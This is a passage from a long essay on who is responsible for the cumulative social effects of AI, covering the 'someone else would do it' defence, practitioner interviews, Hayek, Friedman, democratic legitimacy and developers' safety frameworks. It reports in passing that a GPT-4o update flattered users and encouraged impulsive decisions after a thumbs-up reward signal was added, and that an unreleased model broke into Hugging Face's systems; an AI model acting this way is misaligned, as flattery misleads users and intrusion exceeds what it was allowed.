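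Thompson replies that if this defence excuses one company by pointing to another, it excuses every company in the same way. Nobody would then be responsible for something that several companies deliberately did.

This shows that the defence can't remove all responsibility, but what others would do can still matter. In an example of Parfit's, a hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. You could be the fourth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If a fifth person is ready to take your place on the platform, you should save the ten, because then 110 people live instead of 100.

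In Parfit's case, the fact that someone else will do the job is a reason to leave it to them. AI companies use the same fact to justify doing the job themselves, which also requires the premise that they will do it better than whoever would replace them. That may be true, but it is a claim about a particular company's conduct, and the company should be able to support it.

The prediction also has to be true in some detail, because it isn't enough that somebody would eventually build something similar. The defence has some force in arXiv's case, since several developers released models capable of long tasks shortly before submissions jumped. If one of them had held back, the moderators would probably have faced nearly as many submissions. But if the leader had held back and the others had been six months behind, the moderators would have had six months to prepare. The prediction is also partly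 self-fulfilling, since each company goes ahead because it expects the others to. And while an engineer who takes a job usually fills a post that another engineer would have filled, the founder of a new AI company adds a competitor, which may make the existing ones hurry.

Even if the prediction is true in every detail, it excuses a company only for harm that would have happened anyway, not for failing to say what it knows. No rival can publish that company's usage data in its place.

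### The race to the top

Amodei defends building AI at a careful company partly on the ground that someone else would build it anyway. He also claims that such a company can make its rivals behave better, through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that the company publishes.

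The five-developer example shows how this could work. A developer that acts alone to correct its part of the harm spends 6 and saves itself 2. If its good conduct also attracts recruits and customers worth 5, it comes out 1 ahead, and its rivals have a reason to copy it. Once all five have adopted the practice, none of them stands out for it, but a developer that dropped it would save 6 and lose both the 5 and the 2, so the practice lasts.

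The mechanism could also work where an agreement would fail. In the version of the example where outsiders bear most of the harm, the developers have nothing to gain from one another's restraint, but each would still act if the reward from recruits and customers were above 5.

Recruits and customers have to notice a practice before they can reward it, though, which is a serious difficulty for diffuse harms. Amodei mostly discusses acute risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, describes cases where work on making AI systems explainable gained support once customers visibly wanted it. Customers know when they can't understand a system's output, but someone who buys a writing assistant never sees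 arXiv's support tickets. A recruit may care about the moderators but can't tell which company's model creates the most work for them.

Recruits can see whether a company publishes a serious study of such effects, so the race to the top might spread the practice of giving an account even if it can't directly reward better outcomes. The danger is that rivals copy only the appearance. Deng and colleagues cite research on organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did little about the underlying harm.

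Amodei's main evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He admits that the strategy contains a tension, because a company has more influence over its rivals if it leads the field, but leading also speeds the field up. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He now also wants to slow the frontier down. The tension is especially awkward for diffuse harms, because moderators, teachers and employers mostly need time to adapt, and a faster field gives them less. His claim that total risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic may be correct, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the company.

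### Whom practitioners hold responsible

Interviews with people who build AI suggest that many accept that it does harm but think somebody else should deal with it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. One participant, whose work was far removed from final use, compared the work to making the equipment that makes pipes. If a customer turned a pipe into a gun barrel, the participant reasoned, "I didn't make the gun". An engineer who built translation demos said that the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. A technical lead at a virtual-reality firm with defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users for him.

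Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that the people working on one part can ignore the details of the others. This is a sensible way to write code, but engineers who work this way also learn to treat whatever happens outside their own part as someone else's job, including the combined effect of many parts.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Participants most often blamed the data for problems that AI causes in society. A few developers objected, and one said that his peers couldn't simply ignore what went into their models. Participants consistently said that trade-offs, such as fairness against accuracy, were for other people and institutions to decide. Even someone in a senior AI policy job described his role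 as laying out the options for others. One man, however, blocked his company's chance to automate a university's scholarship decisions for a government because he thought it was a very bad idea. Another expected the market to take care of ethics, since nobody would use a model they didn't trust.

Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia for *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*. These practitioners were a little readier to include themselves among those responsible. They accepted a limited share of responsibility and assigned the rest to the powerful bodies that set the terms of a project, the users, and the systems themselves, which could develop in ways the practitioners didn't control.

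Two smaller findings bear more directly on cumulative effects. The developers studied in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) thought of harm mainly as physical, and ultimately passed the main responsibility to their users. Samuel, Chubb and Derrick interviewed 18 researchers who use AI to study public health in Britain and Canada, and found that the researchers separated the ethics of their work from its impact on society. People with these habits could be conscientious about every project without ever considering the projects' combined effects.

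These studies are small, and none focuses on frontier developers. Anthis and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn events and finished their interviews in 2023, well before the recent AI agents appeared. People may also be more modest about their influence in an interview than they are at work. Still, the pattern appears across several countries and kinds of job.

Companies and the public similarly shift responsibility onto each other, which *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) explains with an "inaction triangle". Citizens blame AI companies for lacking ambition on the climate, while the companies can reply that they only respond to the needs of customers and other stakeholders. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other.

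### Why employees can't settle it alone

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes a developer who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities, and that fixing this may make the tool perform worse. The developer tells management, which may ignore the complaint or threaten to find a replacement. Strümke and colleagues say the example generalises many conversations with developers who approached them at conferences. They argue that it is unrealistic to expect employees to resolve this conflict without support, particularly when most have no training in ethics and no authority to decide what society should accept.

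The review by Deng and colleagues suggests the conflict is common. It found that awareness of ethical problems had grown and that more companies had created jobs to address them. But more than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Many described managers pushing back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

Strümke and colleagues want AI development to become a profession with a binding code, as medicine is. A doctor who refuses to do something unethical can point to a publicly known code, and the hospital will have trouble finding another doctor who is willing. If AI developers had such a code, they could no longer truthfully defend unethical work by saying that someone else would do it. Strümke and colleagues recognise that companies face the same dilemma as their employees, since a careful company may lose ground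 to others. They think that solving it for employees would solve it for companies too, because no company could then find people to do unethical work.

That last step is a lot to expect. Licensing authorities enforce medical codes, but anyone can write software, and a company could hire in countries where the code didn't apply. It is also easier to write a rule against a discriminatory hiring tool than against adding slightly to a flood of papers. But a code could require developers to insist on a study of wider effects before a major release, and protect those who did.

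Employees have sometimes succeeded without a code. In 2018 about 3,000 Google staff signed a letter against the company's work on AI for military drones, and the project was halted. Orr and Davis call the case a "neat and tidy anomaly". The staff were objecting to a single project that Google could cancel, but no company can end diffuse harms by cancelling one project.

### How far the duty reaches deployers and investors

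A developer can't give the whole account of where its AI leads. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributes, knows, controls and can prevent. Under that proposal, the organisation that uses an AI system in a regulated activity keeps the main responsibility for it. But developers should answer for the risks they shape, because the organisation may not know about them. A supplier may have kept the information confidential or may not have known either, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' components work together.

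These tests also give a reasonable division of responsibility for cumulative effects. Take a hospital that uses AI to read scans. It can find out whether its junior doctors are losing the skill to read scans themselves, which the developer can't see, but not whether the same thing is happening in every other hospital. So the hospital owes an account of what happens to its own staff and patients, preferably in a form that someone else can combine with results from elsewhere. A national health service that runs hundreds of hospitals could combine the results itself, so its duty is larger.

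Sometimes only the supplier could notice a problem. The two employers who shared a screening tool couldn't see that the same applicants were failing at both firms, but the company that sold them the tool could have checked.

Investors usually know less than developers or deployers, and their control varies widely. A fund with a large stake and a seat on the board can ask for a study of wider effects before it puts in more money, while someone whose pension includes a few shares can do almost nothing. By Young's measures of power and benefit, the large fund has a substantial responsibility. If it also owns shares across the economy, it has a selfish reason to take up that responsibility, because some of the costs that one AI company imposes on other businesses will reduce its own returns.

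## The view that companies should not choose society's path

A company that studies where AI leads may be tempted to act on what it finds, and some people think that would be worse than not studying the question at all. Decentralisers think nobody should choose society's path, because many people making their own decisions will do better than any planner. Democratic critics think the public should choose it, rather than the executives of a few companies.

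### What no planner can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the decentralisers their main argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which opposed central economic planning. He granted that a panel of experts might gather the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends heavily on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. The people who have this knowledge can use it only if they are free to decide. They can't usefully send it to a central office as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter locally.

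Hayek thought that prices solve much of this problem. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, so manufacturers everywhere use less tin and buy substitutes, and the prices of the substitutes rise too. Few of these manufacturers need to know why tin became scarce.

The same reasoning applies to an AI tutor, whose value depends on the child, the teacher and what the school would do without it. A head teacher knows these things, while the developer sees only usage data. If the developer decided that no pupil under 14 should get full answers, the rule would suit only some classrooms. A school that makes the same mistake harms only its own pupils, and other schools can learn from it. Hayek would not have been happier with several AI companies planning together. He described planning by organised industries, which he also called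 monopoly, as a halfway house that few people like when they see it.

The argument is weakest where there is no price. When AI doubled the number of papers at arXiv, the moderators' time became scarcer, but authors didn't pay more for it, so they had no reason to economise as the users of tin did. Hayek accepted that the "man on the spot" also needs information about the wider economy, and he relied on prices to supply it. Where there are no prices, somebody has to supply that information, and a developer with usage data is well placed to help. So Hayek's reasoning is a good objection to a developer making decisions for schools or archives, but it also supports the developer telling them what it sees.

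### Friedman on other people's money

Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, began from the fact that an executive works for a company's owners, who usually want as much profit as the law and ethical custom allow. If the executive spends more on a social goal than is good for the business, shareholders earn less, customers pay more or employees take home less. Friedman argued that the executive, whom nobody elected, is in effect taxing these people and deciding how to spend the proceeds. In a democracy those are powers of government, and voters, legislatures and courts control how officials use them.

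Friedman also doubted that executives would be good at pursuing social goals. He used the example of fighting inflation. An executive who knows how to run a company isn't necessarily an expert on inflation, and can't say what the company's fair share of fighting it would be. If the effort costs too much, shareholders may replace the executive and customers may go elsewhere.

Friedman's doctrine is less strict than its reputation. Owners can set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, and its managers should then pursue that purpose. Anthropic partly fits this description because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Sole owners may spend their own money as they like. A company may also do good works that pay for themselves, though Friedman disliked the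 label "social responsibility" for them. The doctrine also forbids deception, so a developer would violate it by publicly denying that its products harmed pupils' learning when its own research had found that they did.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) identified a more general exception in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They agree that managers should serve the owners, but point out that owners care about more than money. Under Friedman's division of labour, the company earns the profit and shareholders spend it on causes they choose. This works well for ordinary charity, because a company is no better at giving money to a museum than its shareholders are, but it works badly when the company can avoid a harm more cheaply than anyone else can repair it. In one of their examples, shareholders who worry about mass shootings may achieve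 more if a retailer stops selling high-capacity gun magazines than if they donate the profits from those sales to gun control.

Suppose a developer could limit how many manuscripts each account produces. The limit would cost the developer $1 million in profit and save scientific archives $5 million in extra checking. Without the limit, shareholders could donate the extra $1 million and still cover only a fifth of the archives' extra costs. If they care about science, they should prefer the limit. If the extra checking cost only $500,000, Friedman would be right, because shareholders could pay for all of it and keep the other $500,000. A government could also impose the limit, so the case for the company acting by itself depends on the government being slow or unable to act.

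The limit also has to work, and the owners have to want it. If authors moved to a competitor, the developer would lose its million and the archives would save nothing, so the exception is hardest to use for harms that many products cause. To find out what the owners want, Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such questions. Friedman had objected that in shareholder campaigns some shareholders were taxing others against their will. A vote at least shows what the holders of most shares favour, but shareholders vote in proportion to their wealth, and arXiv's moderators get no vote unless they own shares. Hart and Zingales therefore have a good answer to the charge that executives spend the owners' money without permission, but it doesn't give a company authority over people who don't own it.

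### Do companies and the public want the same speed?

Some decentralisers argue that nobody needs to overrule the AI companies, because what is good for them is close enough to what is good for everyone. Matthew Barnett made this argument in 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can. He was commenting on Sharpe's post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), which described the development of human-level AI as a race in which nobody wanted to be the only one urging caution.

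Barnett replied that AI companies can't push the risk of extinction onto other people the way a factory can dump its waste on them, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill their engineers and investors too. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also spread well beyond the company that got there first. Each company therefore already weighs much of what society would weigh. Barnett drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which society should develop AI faster only as long as the extra growth is worth the extra chance of extinction. He thought that if companies move faster than their critics would like, it is mostly because they see less risk or greater benefits. That would be a disagreement about facts and values, for which an agreement to slow down would be the wrong remedy.

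Another participant in the thread answered that each company weighs the gain from being ahead against only the risk it adds. A company whose models are months behind may lose money on every sale while the leader earns a large margin. It can tell itself that its rivals are already endangering everyone, so a little more risk hardly matters. Its rivals then take the higher level of risk as given and reason the same way.

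This could happen even though a catastrophe would hurt every company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being in the lead is worth 100 to each of five companies, and that each would lose 500 in a catastrophe. A company that skips some tests raises its chance of leading by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10, and raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, an expected loss of 5 for that company. It gains 5 overall. If all five skip the tests, no company's chance of leading changes, but the chance of catastrophe rises by 5 percentage points, and each company is 25 worse off.

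Barnett conceded that competition makes companies take more risk than they otherwise would, but he doubted that the effect was large enough to make the best pace for society much slower than the actual one. The example changes if each company's haste also brings forward medical discoveries worth 6 to every company's owners and staff. If all five hurry, each group gains 30 from the discoveries and loses 25, so the race leaves them better off. Whether the example is more realistic with or without these discoveries depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

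Barnett proposed testing whether companies really wanted everyone to slow down by looking at whether they were lobbying for it, and as far as he knew they weren't. Later evidence counts against his view. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. However, welcoming an essay is much easier than supporting a binding law, and a company in the lead may have other reasons to want everyone to slow down.

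Barnett's argument covers only harms that affect the companies themselves. A global catastrophe would kill a developer's staff, but the work of moderating papers at arXiv falls on other people.

### Slow change and adaptation

Companies may also not need to steer society if it changes slowly enough to correct its mistakes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society slowly. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, and both from the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden improvement in what models can do need not cause an equally sudden change in society. They expect the largest effects to take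 decades, with people staying in control of AI in the meantime. They also argue that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turned out to be normal.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that governments spend on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals, schools, power companies and public agencies would each strengthen their own defences. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this to controlling which models companies may release, partly because competitors can match the best models within months, and partly because a single barrier leaves everyone exposed when it fails. Their approach depends on many organisations working well together, and they admit that the US federal government is not known for coordinating well.

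AI has improved greatly since their first essay, and their recent statements give more weight to the possibility of upheaval. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He also expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will limit the pace of social change, but they expect adapting to take "dramatic institutional change".

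They criticise AI executives for believing that superintelligence will remove those limits. They think some of the industry's strongest critics share this belief and so focus on slowing AI down. They grant that a slower pace can provide valuable time, but they are just as critical of people who treat today's institutions as fixed and try to protect them from all disruption.

The surge in arXiv submissions fits only part of this account. Individual scientists could start using the new AI agents within months, without asking permission, while arXiv capped submissions only after they had doubled. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise a similar exception for deliberate misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt a tool. The exception is probably much wider. Slow institutions delay the remedy more than the harm whenever people can use an AI product on their own and an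 institution has to deal with the results, as when pupils hand in homework written by a chatbot.

### Karpf's case for taking power away

Democratic critics doubt that many separate decisions will produce a good path, but they don't want an AI company to choose one either. Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, wrote his September 2026 article in reply to Amodei's call for a slower pace. Amodei had proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that AI companies in democratic countries commit to common rules, and that there be coordination with China.

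Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei believes what he writes. He concludes that we should take the warnings just seriously enough to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. If AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, how fast it develops is too important for the head of one company to decide, and if it isn't, his warnings give him no special claim to make that decision.

Karpf thinks good intentions offer little protection because commercial pressure distorts them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared, and Karpf observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also thinks that all of the proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

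Karpf gives most attention to the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees working beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earned the same, the money would come from the company's investors. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditors who failed to expose its fraud.

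Bank supervisors also earn less than bankers and sometimes go to work for them, so the point about pay isn't decisive. The legal point is stronger, because an evaluator who stays only as long as the company permits can report a problem but can't make the company fix it. Karpf wants public authorities to do more, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable for harm.

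### Meaning well is not enough

Karpf's case depends partly on Anthropic's incentives, but many democratic critics would object even to a company with perfect motives. They would say it lacks legitimacy, the right to make decisions for other people. A government's legitimacy comes from how it is chosen and held to account, and good results can't substitute for that.

Suppose a developer decides, perhaps correctly, that teenagers spend too much time confiding in chatbots, and redesigns its product to encourage them to talk to their friends instead. Parents who disagree can't vote the designers out and may never learn the reasons for the change. If a school board made a similar rule, parents could question its members in public and replace them at the next election. The redesign might work better than the board's rule, but parents would still have no say in it.

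In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) applied this point to AI. They wrote that asking the public what rules extremely powerful AI should follow wasn't enough, and that someone should first ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports building it. They were also wary of people who want to profit from bringing the world fire and "be trusted as the firefighters". Narayanan also argues for resilience over controls on AI companies, so a person can distrust the companies without favoring tight control of their models.

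AI companies can reply that they can't avoid choosing. A chatbot that encourages teenagers to keep talking also affects them, and somebody designed it that way. This is a good reply, so critics can't reasonably ask companies to make no choices with social effects. But they can ask companies to choose within public rules, and to be more careful when people have fewer alternatives. A family that dislikes one developer's redesigned chatbot can switch to one of its four competitors. But if all five developers agreed on the same design, their choice would affect families much as a law does, even if competition authorities allowed the agreement.

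Companies can also reply that politics is too slow. In an essay from June 2026, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Friedman, who otherwise has little in common with the democratic critics, had already answered this argument in 1970. He wrote that people who say a problem is too urgent for politics have failed to persuade a majority and want to get their way by "undemocratic procedures". This criticism is too harsh when a legislature has never considered the question, which is often the case with a new technology. Even then, a company can at most justify a temporary measure that the legislature can reverse.

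Amodei writes that the risks depend on both the people who build AI and "the societies that govern it", and his November essay proposes principles for legislation. He doesn't claim that companies should decide alone. The remaining complaint is that a company that helps write the law may write it to suit itself.

### Examining and steering

Most of these objections are to steering, which means choosing for other people what AI products should do to society. Examining cumulative effects only requires a developer to find out what its own and other companies' products are doing. The developer can disclose its findings without deciding what anyone should do about them. If a developer had warned arXiv to expect twice as many papers, the archive could have recruited moderators, set a cap earlier or done nothing.

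Much of the criticism therefore doesn't apply to a duty to examine and disclose these effects. Disclosure would give Hayek's "man on the spot" some of the information that prices leave out. The work would cost shareholders money, but if a law required it of every developer, no executive would be levying a private tax, and the work would become part of what Friedman called the "rules of the game". Critics who want the public to decide have even more reason to support the duty, because the public can't choose between paths that only the companies know about.

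A company can still influence society's path through its studies, because it decides which effects to measure and which results to publish. It might measure the hours its tools save but not whether junior staff are still learning the job, then cite the time saved when a legislature considers new rules. Karpf's doubts about evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill apply here too. The problem would be smaller if outsiders chose some of the questions and could check the data, and if a public body such as a citizens' assembly weighed the results.

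Ordinary decisions about a company's own product fall between disclosing and steering. A cap on manuscripts per account affects people who never chose it, but authors can go elsewhere, and the archives can object or ask for a different cap. The legitimacy problem becomes serious when a company tries to use market power, an agreement with its rivals or a law it drafted to set terms that people can't escape.

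### Where the two groups part

Decentralisers and democratic critics both suspect that AI companies will write rules to suit themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an op-ed from the market side, compared Amodei's safety proposals to an approval process that makers of new drugs design to be so expensive that cheap copies never reach the market. Karpf thinks that Amodei favours only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. But the op-ed treats a federal power to block unsafe models as a danger, while Karpf wants public authorities to act more forcefully.

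They would also disagree about who should have decided whether to keep the railway to Ithaca, though neither would have left it to the bus company. A decentraliser could say that travellers showed what the train was worth to them by taking the bus, and that residents who valued it more could have pooled their money to pay for it. A democratic critic could answer that the town should have had a chance to vote on a subsidy before the line closed.

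Decentralisers and democratic critics could both accept a law requiring AI developers to disclose what they know about cumulative effects. Decentralisers would want schools, employers and archives to read the findings and make their own decisions. Democratic critics would expect a public authority to be able to use them to set limits for everyone, including people who would have decided differently.

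## Do companies examine cumulative effects today?

At least two AI developers pay economists and social scientists to study how AI affects society as a whole, contrary to some critics' claim that nobody at these companies examines cumulative effects. However, the published rules for releasing a model mostly leave out the effects that these researchers study. The research matters for disclosure laws, because requiring developers to disclose what they know about cumulative effects would achieve little if they knew nothing.

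### How a developer reviews a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a ChatGPT update went wrong, describes in unusual detail how the company ordinarily released models at the time. Staff first ran automated tests of a new model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced employees then spent hours talking to the model, in what they called "vibe checks". Some safety tests could block a launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. For its most capable models, OpenAI also checked for severe dangers such as help with bioweapons, and people inside and outside the company tried to make the model misbehave. If all this went well, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's.

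Each step examines one model, and the A/B test measures only whether that model's users are happy, so none of these steps would detect extra work for arXiv's moderators.

OpenAI has tightened its procedures since then. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes controls at each stage as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to the public. The company is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for such documentation before any developer continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

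OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, have begun working inside the company. The arrangement includes conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication rules, which partly address Karpf's worry that evaluators would end up looking for jobs at the company they evaluate. The four organisations examine whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring work. Reviews have therefore become much more thorough, but they still concern what a model might do or help an attacker to do.

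### What the safety frameworks cover

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for AI that could do the work of top research teams. Anthropic writes that other risks matter too, but it addresses them through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects planned releases.

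OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must have a plausible way to cause harm, and that harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the danger by testing a model's abilities. The danger must be new, meaning people couldn't already do the same thing with older tools. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

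Job losses show how these criteria apply to a diffuse harm. American employers pay their staff roughly $15 trillion a year, so a lasting 2% fall in total pay would cost workers about $300 billion a year. That is arguably severe enough, though much of the money would go to other people rather than disappear. But however large the losses might become, unemployment fails on measurability, because no test of a model's abilities can measure how many firms will replace staff with it. It also fails on immediacy, because the losses would build up over years and governments could respond to them.

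Criteria like these make sense because a safety team has limited time, and people have a chance to respond to a slow harm after the release but may not have one with an engineered epidemic. But it is hard to know when a slow harm has become impossible to remedy. Kulveit and colleagues argued that as people lose their economic role, they also lose the means of recovering it. If they are right, a company that waits for clear proof that a harm is irreversible will act too late.

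OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, explaining that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Safety experts disagreed about the revised framework as a whole (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI is surely right that it can't protect public debate by itself, but if every developer left persuasion out for that reason, no company's release review would cover it.

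OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, including election interference. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no levels of manipulative ability that would trigger safeguards. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

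Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as automated AI research and models that act against people's intentions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the framework relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a greater risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly.

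*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) quotes Google's definition of harmful manipulation, which covers people misusing a powerful model to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" where the stakes are high. That would include a propaganda campaign, but probably not millions of people gradually coming to rely on the same AI summaries of the news, because nobody would be misusing anything.

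| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | No category | No category | No category |
| Dependence on AI | Only where reliance gives an AI system the chance to commit sabotage | No category | No category |
| Public knowledge | No category | Manipulation campaigns, mainly through monitoring after release | Deliberate, large-scale manipulation |
| Concentration of power | AI-driven research that could quickly upset the global balance of power; misuse by company insiders | No category | No category |
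| Could a finding on these subjects delay a release? | Yes, if it amounts to a catastrophic risk | In principle for manipulation, but with no set threshold | Yes for manipulation, if a model reaches a critical level without adequate safeguards |

When a company's safety framework names a danger, finding that danger in a model can disrupt the company's plans. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its coming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and said the model needed stronger safeguards. These were expensive decisions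 in the middle of a race, so it would be wrong to dismiss the frameworks as public relations, and the dangers they leave out matter for the same reason.

Anthropic already considers the combined effect of many companies when the danger is a catastrophe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that early versions of the company's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic changed this policy in February 2026 and now argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace of AI development.

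The new policy also makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to justify risks by pointing to competitors. If total risk from the industry is high and Anthropic defends going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must publish an analysis of its rivals, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public. If that argument is a major part of the justification, the board and a separate trust must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. This is close to what Parfit asked for, and the company could in principle write the same kind of analysis about scientific publishing or entry-level jobs.

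### What developers tell the public

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared what developers report about their own models with what outsiders find. It examined several hundred release reports and later evaluations for subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of the workers who label data. Developers' reporting was sparse, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Academics and non-profit groups covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they couldn't fill every gap, because only the developer knows things like how much energy a training run used.

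The decline is discouraging, but most of these subjects concern a single model or how a company built it. A developer could report fully on all of them and still know nothing about referees' workloads. The study is therefore better evidence that companies give social questions low priority than that they ignore cumulative effects in particular.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), part of an annual series that scores developers out of 100 for openness, reports that the use and impact of models after release were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least in 2025, along with training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions about usage data and scored several companies for the first time, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

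Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan suggests that major companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Amodei's race to the top would require a stronger incentive to score well.

A disclosure index can't show what a company studies in private. A developer might know a great deal about how pupils use its chatbot and publish none of it, for fear of lawsuits or because the data would help a competitor. The low scores do mean that outsiders can't tell which companies study cumulative effects.

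### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This is a small example of how changes that each look good can combine badly, even when one company controls all of them and tests the result.

The update combined several improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. In one change, OpenAI added a new reward signal to the reinforcement learning by counting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings towards each answer's score. This is sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

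Suppose, for illustration, that the original training favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 4 points. One change moves the balance 3 points towards flattery, and another moves it 2 points. With either change alone, the frank answer is still ahead, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 1 point. An engineer who tested each change separately and looked only at which answer was ahead would have found no problem.

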